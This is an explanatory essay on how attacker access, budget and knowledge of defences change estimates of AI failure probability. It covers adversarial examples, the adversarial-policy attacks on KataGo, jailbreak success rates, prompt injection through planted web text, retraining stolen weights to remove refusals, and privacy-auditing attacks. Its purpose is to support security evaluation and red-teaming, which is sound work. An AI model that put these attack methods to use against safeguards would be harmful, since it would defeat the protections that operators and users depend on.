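# How Attacker Access Should Change Estimates of AI Failure Probability

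## Why a model that rarely fails can be made to fail reliably

The failure probability of an AI model is the chance that it produces a particular bad outcome, such as a chatbot giving usable help with a crime. This chance depends on who supplies the inputs, so the single number people tend to quote is rarely enough. Ordinary users run into failures by accident, while an attacker searches for them. The attacker's success depends on how much of the system they can see and change, and on their resources. A model that fails once in a million ordinary requests can still fail nearly every time against a capable attacker.

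A *failure* is a specific bad outcome, defined before its probability is estimated. The *natural failure rate* is how often that outcome happens in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cause it. *Attacker access* is what an attacker can observe, send and alter in the system. It ranges from typing into a chat window to holding the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, which allow an attacker to run, inspect and retrain it. *Attacker budget* is the time, queries, computing power, money and accounts an attacker has available.

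Researchers roughly distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access includes everything, so the attacker can use the weights to calculate the *gradient* and find which small input changes move the output most towards a chosen result.

A careful estimator needs the *conditional failure probability*, which is the probability of failure given a stated level of attacker access, budget and knowledge of the defences. Experiments measure an *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts (or of target requests) on which one given attack causes the failure. The two differ whenever the attacker could have done better than the attack in the experiment.

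### An average and a search

If a model fails on one ordinary request in a million, a service that handles ten million requests a day will produce about ten failures a day, scattered among users who mostly did not want them. Someone who wanted a failure but sent only ordinary requests would need roughly 690,000 of them for an even chance of getting one.

Attackers choose an input, look at the model's response, and use it to choose the next input. Suppose *E* is the set of all inputs on which the model fails. The natural failure rate weights each input in *E* by how often people send it, so an input that nobody has ever sent counts for nothing. An attacker can use that input as well as any other in *E*, and needs only one that their access lets them send and their budget lets them find. When *E* is tiny, the model performs very well on average, but we can infer very little from that about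 how hard it is for an attacker to find a failure.

### How rare errors can be close to everything

Rare errors can still be easy to cause deliberately, as research on image classifiers shows. A small alteration to a picture, often too small to see, can change the label a classifier gives it. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) reduced the problem to a simple task without images in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a small neural network to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new random points without a mistake.

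They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and following the network's gradients along the surface of the sphere, so that every point on the way was a legitimate input with the same correct answer. On the inner sphere, they reached an error after an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A search can therefore find an error close to almost any point, even though the classifier looks perfect when tested on random points.

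On these spheres, this must happen to any model with a small but fixed error rate. Suppose a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, with the errors placed as far as possible from all other points. They would then form a single cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap holding 1% of the surface is a small polar patch. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap holding 1% must extend to within about a tenth of a radius of the equator, which puts its edge near most points on the sphere. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in ten million, this bound is about 0.23, not far above the 0.18 from the experiment.

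A second network in the same paper was simple enough to analyse exactly. Its decision rule had 500 coefficients, and the model was free of errors only if every one fell within a known range. After training on a million points, 325 of them were out of range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, far too low for random sampling ever to detect. With unlimited training data, the same design got all 500 coefficients right and made no errors. The paper's result links the error rate to the distance to the nearest error, so it applies only when the error rate is above zero and doesn't prove that every model can be broken.

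### The example worked through

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the argument to images. It starts with a photograph that a classifier reads correctly and adds random noise, drawn independently for every colour value of every pixel from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The classifier will misread some share of the noisy copies. The argument then assumes that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near this photograph.

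With a flat boundary, only one thing about the noise matters, namely how far it pushes the picture straight towards the boundary. That push is itself a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The classifier errs when the push exceeds the distance *d* to the boundary, so

error rate = Φ(−d/s), and therefore d = −s × Φ⁻¹(error rate),

where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve that lies below t. For an error rate of one in a million, Φ⁻¹ is −4.75. The nearest error is 4.75*s* away.

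The noise vector is far longer than the distance to the nearest error. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The noise shifts each by about *s*, so by Pythagoras's theorem its total length is about *s* × √150,528, or 388*s*. The nearest error is therefore some 80 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is, even though only one in a million of those copies causes an error. If *s* is a tenth of the full brightness range and the change needed to reach the nearest error is spread evenly over the picture, each value changes by about a third of one level on the usual 256-level scale.

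Random noise is long, but almost all of its length lies in directions that make no difference. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a step of only 4.75*s* to reach the boundary, while a step of the same length in a random direction typically moves about 0.01*s* towards the boundary or away from it. Whether an attacker can find the right direction depends on their access. Someone with the weights can calculate it, while someone who sees only outputs has to find it by trial and error, which takes queries.

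The formula also shows how little an attacker loses when the natural rate improves.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33*s* | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09*s* | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75*s* | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00*s* | 65 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03*s* | 55 |

Reducing a model's failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion makes failures a thousand times rarer for ordinary users, but it moves the nearest error only about a quarter farther away.

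### What the flat boundary leaves out

The flat-boundary formula gives a fair first estimate of the distance to the nearest error, but it can't be treated as a safety margin because real decision boundaries curve. Ford and colleagues took test images from two standard collections and compared the noise level that produced 1% errors with the nearest error a gradient-based search could find. Most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. On one photograph of a panda, the classifier mistook one noisy copy in a thousand for a miniature poodle. According to the formula, the nearest such error should have been at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any misclassification found one at 0.024, roughly ten times closer than the formula's figure.

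The formula can also underestimate the distance to the nearest error. Imagine a classifier that misclassifies every picture more than about 391*s* from the clean photograph, and no others. Its error rate in noise would still be about one in a million, although the nearest error would be about 391*s* away. At that error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 4.75*s* of an error whatever the shape of the boundary, but nothing follows about the clean photograph without an assumption about shape. Ford and colleagues found two exceptions to the pattern: a classifier trained on attacked images, whose errors were further away than the formula predicts, and a model for handwritten digits that had become resistant to small changes while getting worse in noise.

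Real pictures are also not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tried to extend their theorem to handwritten digits. They found that a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the images could lie at an average distance of 6.59, whereas an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone did not force that network's errors to be so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, similarly treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

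Something else must be bringing the errors near, and it may be the shape of the data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes that natural data occupies few of the dimensions available to it. Training teaches a classifier to behave well on that data, but many directions lead away from it, and the classifier's behaviour in those directions is more or less arbitrary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". In a collection of small pictures with 3,072 values each, natural images of a class vary along only 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. The images that one network confidently assigned to a class varied along about 3,060, so almost any picture is close to something that network would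 classify as a cat. It was right on 94.78% of ordinary test images and on none of them under attack. One of the more robust of the 18 networks studied was still right on about 71% under attack, and its classes filled far fewer dimensions. This is a correlation across existing networks, so it does not yet show that shrinking the classes would make networks robust.

Distance is harder to apply to a language model, because text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness, and an attacker on a chatbot doesn't need to keep the change small anyway. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a comparable argument that doesn't use distance. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, where the ill-behaved part has a small starting weight α. A prompt shifts the odds between the two. If each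 sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by some typical factor, the length the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If that factor is about 2.7, a starting weight of one in a million takes about 14 sentences to overcome, and one in a billion takes about 21. Rarity is therefore weak protection in this setting too, for much the same reason as in the table above. The theorem assumes, above all, that the two parts are different enough for a prompt to separate them, and it wouldn't apply to a model with the behaviour removed altogether.

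### A superhuman program that loses to a novice

These arguments concern where errors lie, but it takes experiments to show whether an attacker can reach those errors with a practical amount of effort. The cleanest experiment comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. At its usual settings, KataGo is well beyond the best human players. Failure is unusually easy to define here because it means losing the game.

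The attacker was another Go program with grey-box access. It could feed any board position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it had no access to the weights or gradients. KataGo stayed frozen while the attacker played game after game against it and learned from its own moves. In the evaluation games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games, but only against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. The researchers then patched the weakness it used, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions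 per move, enough to be far stronger than any human, the attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched version and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker beat KataGo without playing Go well. Amateurs beat it, and it earned roughly a novice's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public server. In the games it lost to the attacker, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game.

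The attacker also won some games against two other superhuman programs it had not played before, beating Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (about 6%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (about 3.5%). Researchers call this a *transfer attack*, an attack developed on one model and used on another. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

People did much better with the strategy than the attacking program had. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's game records and then played without algorithmic help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. He later beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each examined 100,000 positions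 per move. Other players have since repeated the strategy against several programs, and according to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it is simple enough for an amateur.

This is the most awkward finding for anyone estimating failure probabilities. Discovering the weakness took grey-box access and over 2,000 days of processor time, but using it afterwards only required playing against the bot. One opponent now knew about the weakness, although neither the bot on the server nor its opponents' access to it had changed.

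### Three attempts at a defence

In response to the attack, KataGo's developer began in December 2022 to start a small share of the program's training games, 0.08%, from positions typical of it. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when that network searched only lightly. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, against the defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Testing the defence with the original attacker alone would have missed this weakness. The further training made theirs an *adaptive attack*, one that the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence in place.

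Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied later versions of KataGo and added two defences of their own. In the first, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo, over nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. The researchers then trained new attackers against each finished defence.

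| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (different attacker) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| The same, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

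The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds was nearly useless once KataGo searched harder, and undefended KataGo had never resisted attack that well. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train the program it beat, and training the one that won 42% of its games against heavy search took 26%. A human expert could repeat several of the new attacks by hand.

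Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes relatively little compute. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks used 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. This gives them some hope, since training on enough attacks might one day protect against all of them. But so far the defended programs have mostly learned to resist only the attacks they were trained on. To a human player, the new attacks look like slight variations on the old one and are no harder to counter.

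Go favours the attacker in some ways, because the attacker gets unlimited practice against a frozen copy of the program. The operator of a hosted model can limit queries, close accounts and change the defences during an attack. Tseng and colleagues left defences that adapt in this way for later work. Go also has features that favour the defender, because the rules allow only a few hundred possible moves on each turn and the program is far better at its task than any person.

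Leela Zero's failure rate depends on its opponent. It almost never loses to the strongest human professionals, but it lost 6% of its games against an attacking program trained only against KataGo. A man who had read the attacking program's game records then beat Leela Zero at a setting that even top professionals normally cannot handle. Leela Zero was the same program each time, so a figure for how often it fails is meaningless unless the opponent is specified.

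## Specifying what the attacker can see, change and spend

Cryptographers have specified their opponents for far longer than AI researchers have. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and the instructions, so that only the key has to be secret. Applied to a chatbot, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the attacker knows which filters surround the model and roughly what they block. The analogy is weaker for the key, because an AI model has no short secret that its owner can replace after a leak. The nearest equivalent is the weights, and a stolen copy of them keeps working.

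### Time, queries and advantage

Kerckhoffs's principle covers what the attacker knows but not what resources they have. Proofs in cryptographic theory long treated those resources loosely. They typically showed that an attacker with a reasonable amount of computing time has a vanishing chance of success as keys get longer, but they gave no number for a particular cipher with a particular key. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) uses *concrete security*, which does give numbers: a scheme meets its target if no attacker with running time *t* and *q* queries has an advantage above ε.

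The advantage measures how much better the attacker does than someone guessing. In one standard test, the attacker submits pairs of messages, and the system encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair. The attacker has to say which. The advantage is twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one. An attacker who guesses is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while one who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

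Even with a sound cipher, security depends on how much encrypted data the attacker has seen. When CBC, a common way of encrypting long messages, is used with a cipher that works on 64-bit blocks, the attacker's advantage grows roughly as *q*²/2⁶⁴, where *q* is the number of encrypted blocks they have seen. After a million blocks, or 8 megabytes, it is about one in 18 million. After a billion blocks, or 8 gigabytes, it is about 5%. A thousand times more data makes the attacker about a million times more likely to succeed, so a user learns very little from being told the scheme is "secure" without being told *q*.

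Cryptographers specify access separately from the budget. In a *known-plaintext attack*, the attacker sees some messages and their encrypted versions but doesn't choose the messages. In a *chosen-plaintext attack*, the attacker chooses the messages, as in the test above. A *chosen-ciphertext attack* also lets the attacker submit encrypted texts, other than the one they are trying to read, and see the decrypted results.

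A system that is secure at one of these levels may not be secure at the next. Damgård (2001), in *From Known-Plaintext Security to Chosen-Plaintext Security*, studied ciphers guaranteed to resist only known-plaintext attacks. CBC built on such a cipher also resists known-plaintext attacks but may fail against chosen-plaintext ones. Counter mode, another widely used method, may not resist even known-plaintext attacks when built on such a cipher.

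AI developers can use the form of these statements but not the proofs behind them. If the underlying cipher is sound, a concrete security bound covers every attacker within the stated limits, including those using methods not yet invented. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that widely used learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. The figure that replaces ε for an AI system therefore has to come from experiments and judgement.

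### Scoring the cost of an attack

Concrete security fixes the attacker's resources and limits their chance of success. Product certifiers instead start with an attack that succeeds and score what it requires. Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors and adds them up to get the *attack potential* an attacker needs.

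| Factor | Lowest | In between | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and use the attack | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4; up to three months: 10 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
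| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke kinds: 9 |

A total of up to 9 points is rated "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate" and 20 to 24 "high". A product fails certification if even one attack at or below the level it is supposed to resist succeeds. For example, a product that is supposed to resist attackers of high potential fails if an evaluator breaks it with an attack worth 21 points.

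The methodology gives the example of a terminal that protects accounts with a number of four to six digits. In the worst case, the user picks four digits. The rules forbid repeated digits and simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities, so a single guess has about a 0.02% chance of being right. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. On average they need 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours, so the low chance per guess gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The attack scores one point, because it takes no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment and nobody controls access to the terminals.

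Two features of the scheme suit hosted AI models well. First, opportunity includes the number of product samples an attacker needs, since some attacks destroy the sample. Similarly, an attacker loses an account if the provider closes it after a suspicious request. Second, the scheme accounts for attackers sharing their work. Under its scoring, the original attack on KataGo required experts (6 points) and specialised equipment (4 points), plus points for the time it took. After the researchers published the strategy, an amateur could use it, which would score perhaps 3 points.

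The point values need more caution, because the methodology describes them as not mathematically proven and instructs evaluators to adjust them to the technology. Adding points also treats the factors as contributing separately, although the methodology notes that expertise can substitute for time and that one weakness can make another easier to exploit. A more basic problem for AI is that the list has no entry for whether the attacker can see token probabilities or retrain the model, and these can matter more than anything in the table.

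### What "black-box" leaves open

Taxonomies of attacks on machine learning fill this gap. NIST separates what attackers can do from what they know. For generative AI it lists four capabilities:

- **Query access** lets the attacker send inputs to the model. It varies with how many settings they control and how much comes back, such as token probabilities.
- **Resource control** lets them change documents or web pages that the model will read while working.
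- **Training data control** lets them insert or modify some of the examples the model learns from.
- **Model control** lets them change the weights, either through a fine-tuning service or because the weights are openly available.

In this taxonomy, black-box, grey-box and white-box describe what the attacker knows. White-box knowledge includes the defences, and grey-box covers an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

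Researchers don't agree on where black-box access ends. If it means seeing only the model's outputs, an attacker who also receives token probabilities has grey-box access. But NIST's black-box attacks use ordinary queries, which it says can return the model's confidence scores. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), likewise lists some attacks as black-box even though they come from a category defined by its use of internal scores. Two "black-box" success rates can therefore describe attackers who see quite different things, so it is safer to state exactly what the interface returns.

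"Model control" is also too broad a category for an estimate. It covers both a customer of a fine-tuning service, who sees no gradients and submits examples that the provider can inspect and reject, and someone with the weights, who can retrain the model in private as often as they like. Xu and colleagues leave out both kinds of retraining, along with access to the training data and the ability to write the opening of the model's reply. Those limits are reasonable for a survey, but a model that did well in their tests could still fail easily against an attacker with one of those abilities.

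The specification should also list the attacker's knowledge of the defences separately. Someone who has stolen the weights may not know what the provider's output filter does, while an ordinary chat user may have read a detailed description of it.

### A security game for AI systems

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, adapt the cryptographers' game to AI. A set of flags records what the attacker may do, and the game runs from training to a final answer:

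1. The system trains in rounds, drawing new data each time. If the flag *inject_learn* is on for a round, the attacker can replace that round's data. If *see_model* is on, they see the model that the round produces.
2. After the last round, *see_model* gives the attacker the finished model, which amounts to white-box access. The flag *black_box* lets them send it queries.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt. With *inject_infer* on, they also choose the context, meaning the other material the model reads, such as system instructions, retrieved documents and the results of tools.
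4. The model answers, and the attacker wins if the answer is unacceptable.

A separate check rules out trivial wins, such as when an attacker trains the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus a baseline failure probability for the system without an attacker. If the baseline is 2% and the attacker wins 60% of the time, the advantage is 0.58. The baseline has to hold for any efficient method of choosing prompts without seeing the model, including one that searches for the hardest prompts, so it can be much higher than the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

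The flags are a good start because they make combinations of access explicit. A fine-tuning customer, for example, has *inject_learn* for the last round and *black_box* afterwards. But the game needs several additions before anyone can use it for an estimate. It has no grey-box setting. Its only limit on attackers' resources is that their computation must be efficient, as in older cryptographic theory, so it doesn't distinguish a hundred queries from a hundred million. It also lets the attacker choose the user's prompt in every case, which overstates the access of someone who plants text in a web page and has to wait for a stranger's assistant to read it.

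Stolen weights cause a further problem because the game is scored on the answer from the developer's own model, while a thief can retrain a copy and use that instead. An estimator could represent this as an extra round of training with *inject_learn* on, but the check for trivial wins might then throw out the result. The estimator should keep it, because a thief who has trained away a model's refusals has obtained the answer even if the win counts as trivial.

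### Measuring one system against six attackers

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on attacker access comes from privacy research. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested neural networks trained with *differential privacy*, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example. In the version it tested, training caps each example's influence and adds random noise. If the guaranteed bound is 4, including an example can make any observation at most e⁴, or about 55, times more likely, apart from a tiny allowance.

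In each experiment, an attacker supplied two training sets that differed in one example, the researchers trained a model on one of them, chosen at random, and the attacker guessed which one they had used. The researchers repeated most experiments 1,000 times and converted the attacker's error rates into a lower limit on the leakage, in the same units as the guarantee. They did this for six attackers, each more powerful than the last.

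| Attacker | What they see | What they change | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Final model's confidence scores | Nothing | 0.31 against a bound of 4 |
| Static poisoning | Final model | One training example | Higher than with API access |
| Intermediate poisoning | Every version of the model during training | One training example | 0.25 against a bound of 2 |
| Adaptive poisoning | Every version | A new example at each step | 0.37 against a bound of 2 |
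| Gradient attack | Every version | A gradient used in training | 0.3 against a bound of 1 |
| Dataset attack | Every version | A gradient and the whole dataset | 3.6 against a bound of 4 |

The figures come from different datasets and bounds, so only some are directly comparable. The 0.25 and 0.37 both come from shopping records, and the 0.31 comes from a collection of small photographs. Even so, under the same guarantee of 4, the API attacker demonstrated a factor of about 1.4 and the strongest attacker a factor of about 37.

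Access doesn't explain the whole difference. The API attacker guessed that the example was present in 1.7% of the models that had trained on it and in 0.2% of those that had not. Taken at face value, those rates imply a leakage of about 2.1. The reported 0.31 is much lower because it allows for chance in 1,000 trials with so few positive guesses. The same allowance for chance means that even an attacker who guessed correctly all 1,000 times could have shown a leakage of no more than 5.60. The strongest attacker also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers set the learning rate to zero for that test. This stopped the model from learning and removed the noise that ordinary training would have added.

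The steps in between show that kinds of access interact. Seeing every intermediate version of the model helped the poisoning attacker only slightly by itself, but it helped more when the attacker could also change the poisoned example at each step. A points system that adds separate scores for seeing and changing would miss this interaction.

A low measurement for a weak attacker may mean either that the limited access protects the data or that researchers haven't found the best attack the access allows. Nasr and colleagues thought it unlikely that better attacks would close the gap entirely for attackers who can alter only training examples, though they didn't rule out stronger ones. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) continued the comparison by removing the attacker's access to gradients and model updates in stages. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in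 the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) then described attackers who see only the final model and still, in certain scenarios, extract everything the guarantee permits. In those scenarios, hiding the intermediate versions added no protection, and the earlier attacks had been too weak to show this.

### Writing the probability down

The conditional failure probability can now be written as

P(F | *a*, *b*, *k*),

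where F is the failure, *a* the attacker's access, *b* their budget and *k* their knowledge of the defences. The definition of F should include who decides whether it has happened. Xu and colleagues judge the model's reply against the harmful request the attacker started with, because the prompt that finally gets through may look quite different.

P(F | *a*, *b*, *k*) should be the probability that the failure would occur if an attacker with access *a*, budget *b* and knowledge *k* tried to cause it. Counting failures among everyone who currently has access *a* would not measure this. The people who have a company's weights today, for example, are mostly its employees, and very few of them are trying to make the model misbehave, so such a count could make the highest level of access look the safest. Whether anyone will try is a separate estimate, and a hard one. According to Common Criteria,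 an attacker's motivation is little help in estimating the probability of an attack, except at the extremes.

### Three meanings of "20%"

Even with F, *a*, *b* and *k* filled in, a probability of 20% can mean different things. It can be a *frequency over repeated samples*, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same input may cause a failure on one attempt in five. It can be a *share of target requests*, where an attack gets answers to 20 out of 100 forbidden questions. Or it can be a *credence*, or degree of belief, that an attacker of this kind will find any working attack.

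The difference shows up as soon as the attacker tries again. The table assumes that repeated attempts are independent.

| What the 20% means | After one attempt per request | After 20 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds on one attempt in five | 20% of requests answered | 98.8% of requests answered |
| A fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 20% answered | 20% answered |
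| There is a 20% chance that the attacker has a method that always works | All or none answered | No change |

A test that makes one attempt at each of 100 requests can't distinguish the first two rows. Xu and colleagues criticise the field for obscuring this kind of difference, noting that an attack can have a high success rate and still not work consistently. Repeating each request is an easy way to tell the two cases apart.

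Credence is harder to measure because it concerns a search that may happen only once. It also combines differently across attackers, because their searches target the same model and so are not independent. Suppose ten attackers each have a 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If their searches were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if no jailbreak is within reach of their budget, all ten will fail, and if one is fairly easy to find, most of them will succeed. If any of them published it, everyone else would have it too.

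A complete estimate often needs all three meanings of probability. For example, an estimator might have 30% credence that an attacker will find a method that gets usable answers to at least half of the target requests within ten attempts each. The "half" is a share of requests, and whether ten attempts are enough depends on the frequency of success.

### More access cannot hurt the best attacker

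Suppose that S(*a*, *b*, *k*) is the set of all strategies open to an attacker. The best possible attacker achieves

V(*a*, *b*, *k*) = the highest probability of F that any strategy in S(*a*, *b*, *k*) can reach.

(Strictly, this is the least upper bound, in case no single strategy reaches the highest value.) Now give the attacker extra access, *a*′, which includes everything in *a*. Every old strategy is still available, because the attacker can ignore whatever is new. The highest value over a larger set can't be lower than the highest value over a smaller one, so

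V(*a*′, *b*, *k*) ≥ V(*a*, *b*, *k*).

The same argument applies to a larger budget and to additional true information about the defences.

Measured success rates can fall as access increases, because real attackers aren't optimal. Suppose one team of testers succeeds on 60% of requests through an API, and another team with the weights succeeds on 35%. The second team did worse because it used a weaker attack, when it could have used the first team's. An estimator should therefore treat the best result at one level of access as a minimum for any level that includes it. Here, that means entering at least 60% for attackers who have the weights as well as the API.

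Inferences in the other direction are much weaker. Poor results from well-equipped attackers are some evidence that less well-equipped ones will do no better, but only if the well-equipped attackers came close to the best possible attack. The privacy experiments show that it is hard to know whether they did.

The rule also requires the system to stay the same. A provider may watch its fine-tuning customers more closely than its chat users, or ask them for identification. If just signing up for fine-tuning brings extra monitoring, the customer faces a different defence and can't fall back on everything a chat user could do. Getting access may also take money or time, which leaves the attacker with more access but a smaller budget, and the rule doesn't determine which effect is larger.

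### Some kinds of access have no ranking

The rule compares two attackers only when one can do everything the other can. In many pairs, each attacker can do something the other can't, so access levels are only *partly ordered*. A chat user writes the prompt and reads the reply. Someone who plants instructions in a web page does neither, but their text may reach an assistant that can read another person's email. An API customer who sees token probabilities but can't fine-tune can't be clearly ranked against one who can fine-tune but doesn't see the probabilities.

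The ranking also depends on the failure. If F is a usable answer to a forbidden request, an attacker with the weights is in the strongest position, because they can retrain the model and run it without the provider's filters. If F is a hosted assistant revealing a customer's files, the weights alone are not enough, because they don't contain the files. The attacker can test attacks on a private copy but still needs a way to get text into the customer's session.

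Estimators therefore can't assume that white-box access is the worst case. For each failure, they should list the plausible kinds of access, remove any that another fully includes, and estimate the rest separately. Attackers who combine two kinds of access need their own estimate, because they can do at least as well as with either kind alone and may do considerably better, as the adaptive poisoning attacker did.

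### A form to fill in

A specification should separate finding an attack from using it, because the two can require very different access and resources, as they did with KataGo. Common Criteria similarly assumes that whoever works out an attack produces a step-by-step script that works on other copies of the product.

The form below has a column for each stage and is filled in for an imaginary attacker on a hosted chatbot. The system is one dated version of the model with its filters switched on. A failure is a usable answer to one of 200 forbidden requests, and two specialists judge whether an answer is usable.

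| Entry | While finding an attack | While using it |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Replies and token probabilities from the API; the weights of a similar open model | Replies in the chat window |
| Sends | Any text, by program | Typed messages |
| Alters | Nothing in the hosted system; anything in the open model | Nothing |
| Knows about the defences | That input and output filters exist, and what they are for | The same, plus the finished method |
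| People and time | Two experts for four weeks | One person without special skills, an hour per request |
| Queries | 50,000 | 10 per request |
| Computing power and money | $5,000 | The price of a subscription |
| Accounts | 20, each lost after repeated warnings | One |

The estimate goes below the table, with an explanation of what it means, such as the 30% credence described above. The estimator should also record which entries the tests matched. If the form specifies four weeks but the testers had two days, the estimate has to account for the difference.

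A blank entry should count as unlimited. If a developer claims that its model resists attackers with API access but sets no limit on queries, the claim covers an attacker who sends a hundred million queries. A developer who intends a narrower claim can enter a limit.

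## Measuring the failure rate when nobody is attacking

To judge how much an attacker adds, an evaluator needs to know the natural failure rate. The evaluator can measure it by sending the model ordinary requests and counting the failures. Suppose 30,000 independent requests produce no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 10,000. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1 in 10,000. For any large sample without failures, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of requests.

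A model with a failure rate right at that bound would still fail 1,000 times a day on a service with 10 million daily requests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluator would need about 30 million requests without a failure. Estimating a rare failure's rate also takes many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million runs.

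The bound doesn't hold if the requests aren't independent. An evaluator might reach 30,000 by sampling 100 replies to each of 300 prompts. Suppose one kind of prompt always causes the failure and makes up 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 prompts is of that kind, so the test would probably find no failures even though the true rate is ten times the supposed upper bound.

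### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tested direct sampling on real traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or deceiving the user about tools. After the new model's release, they applied the same graders to its actual traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

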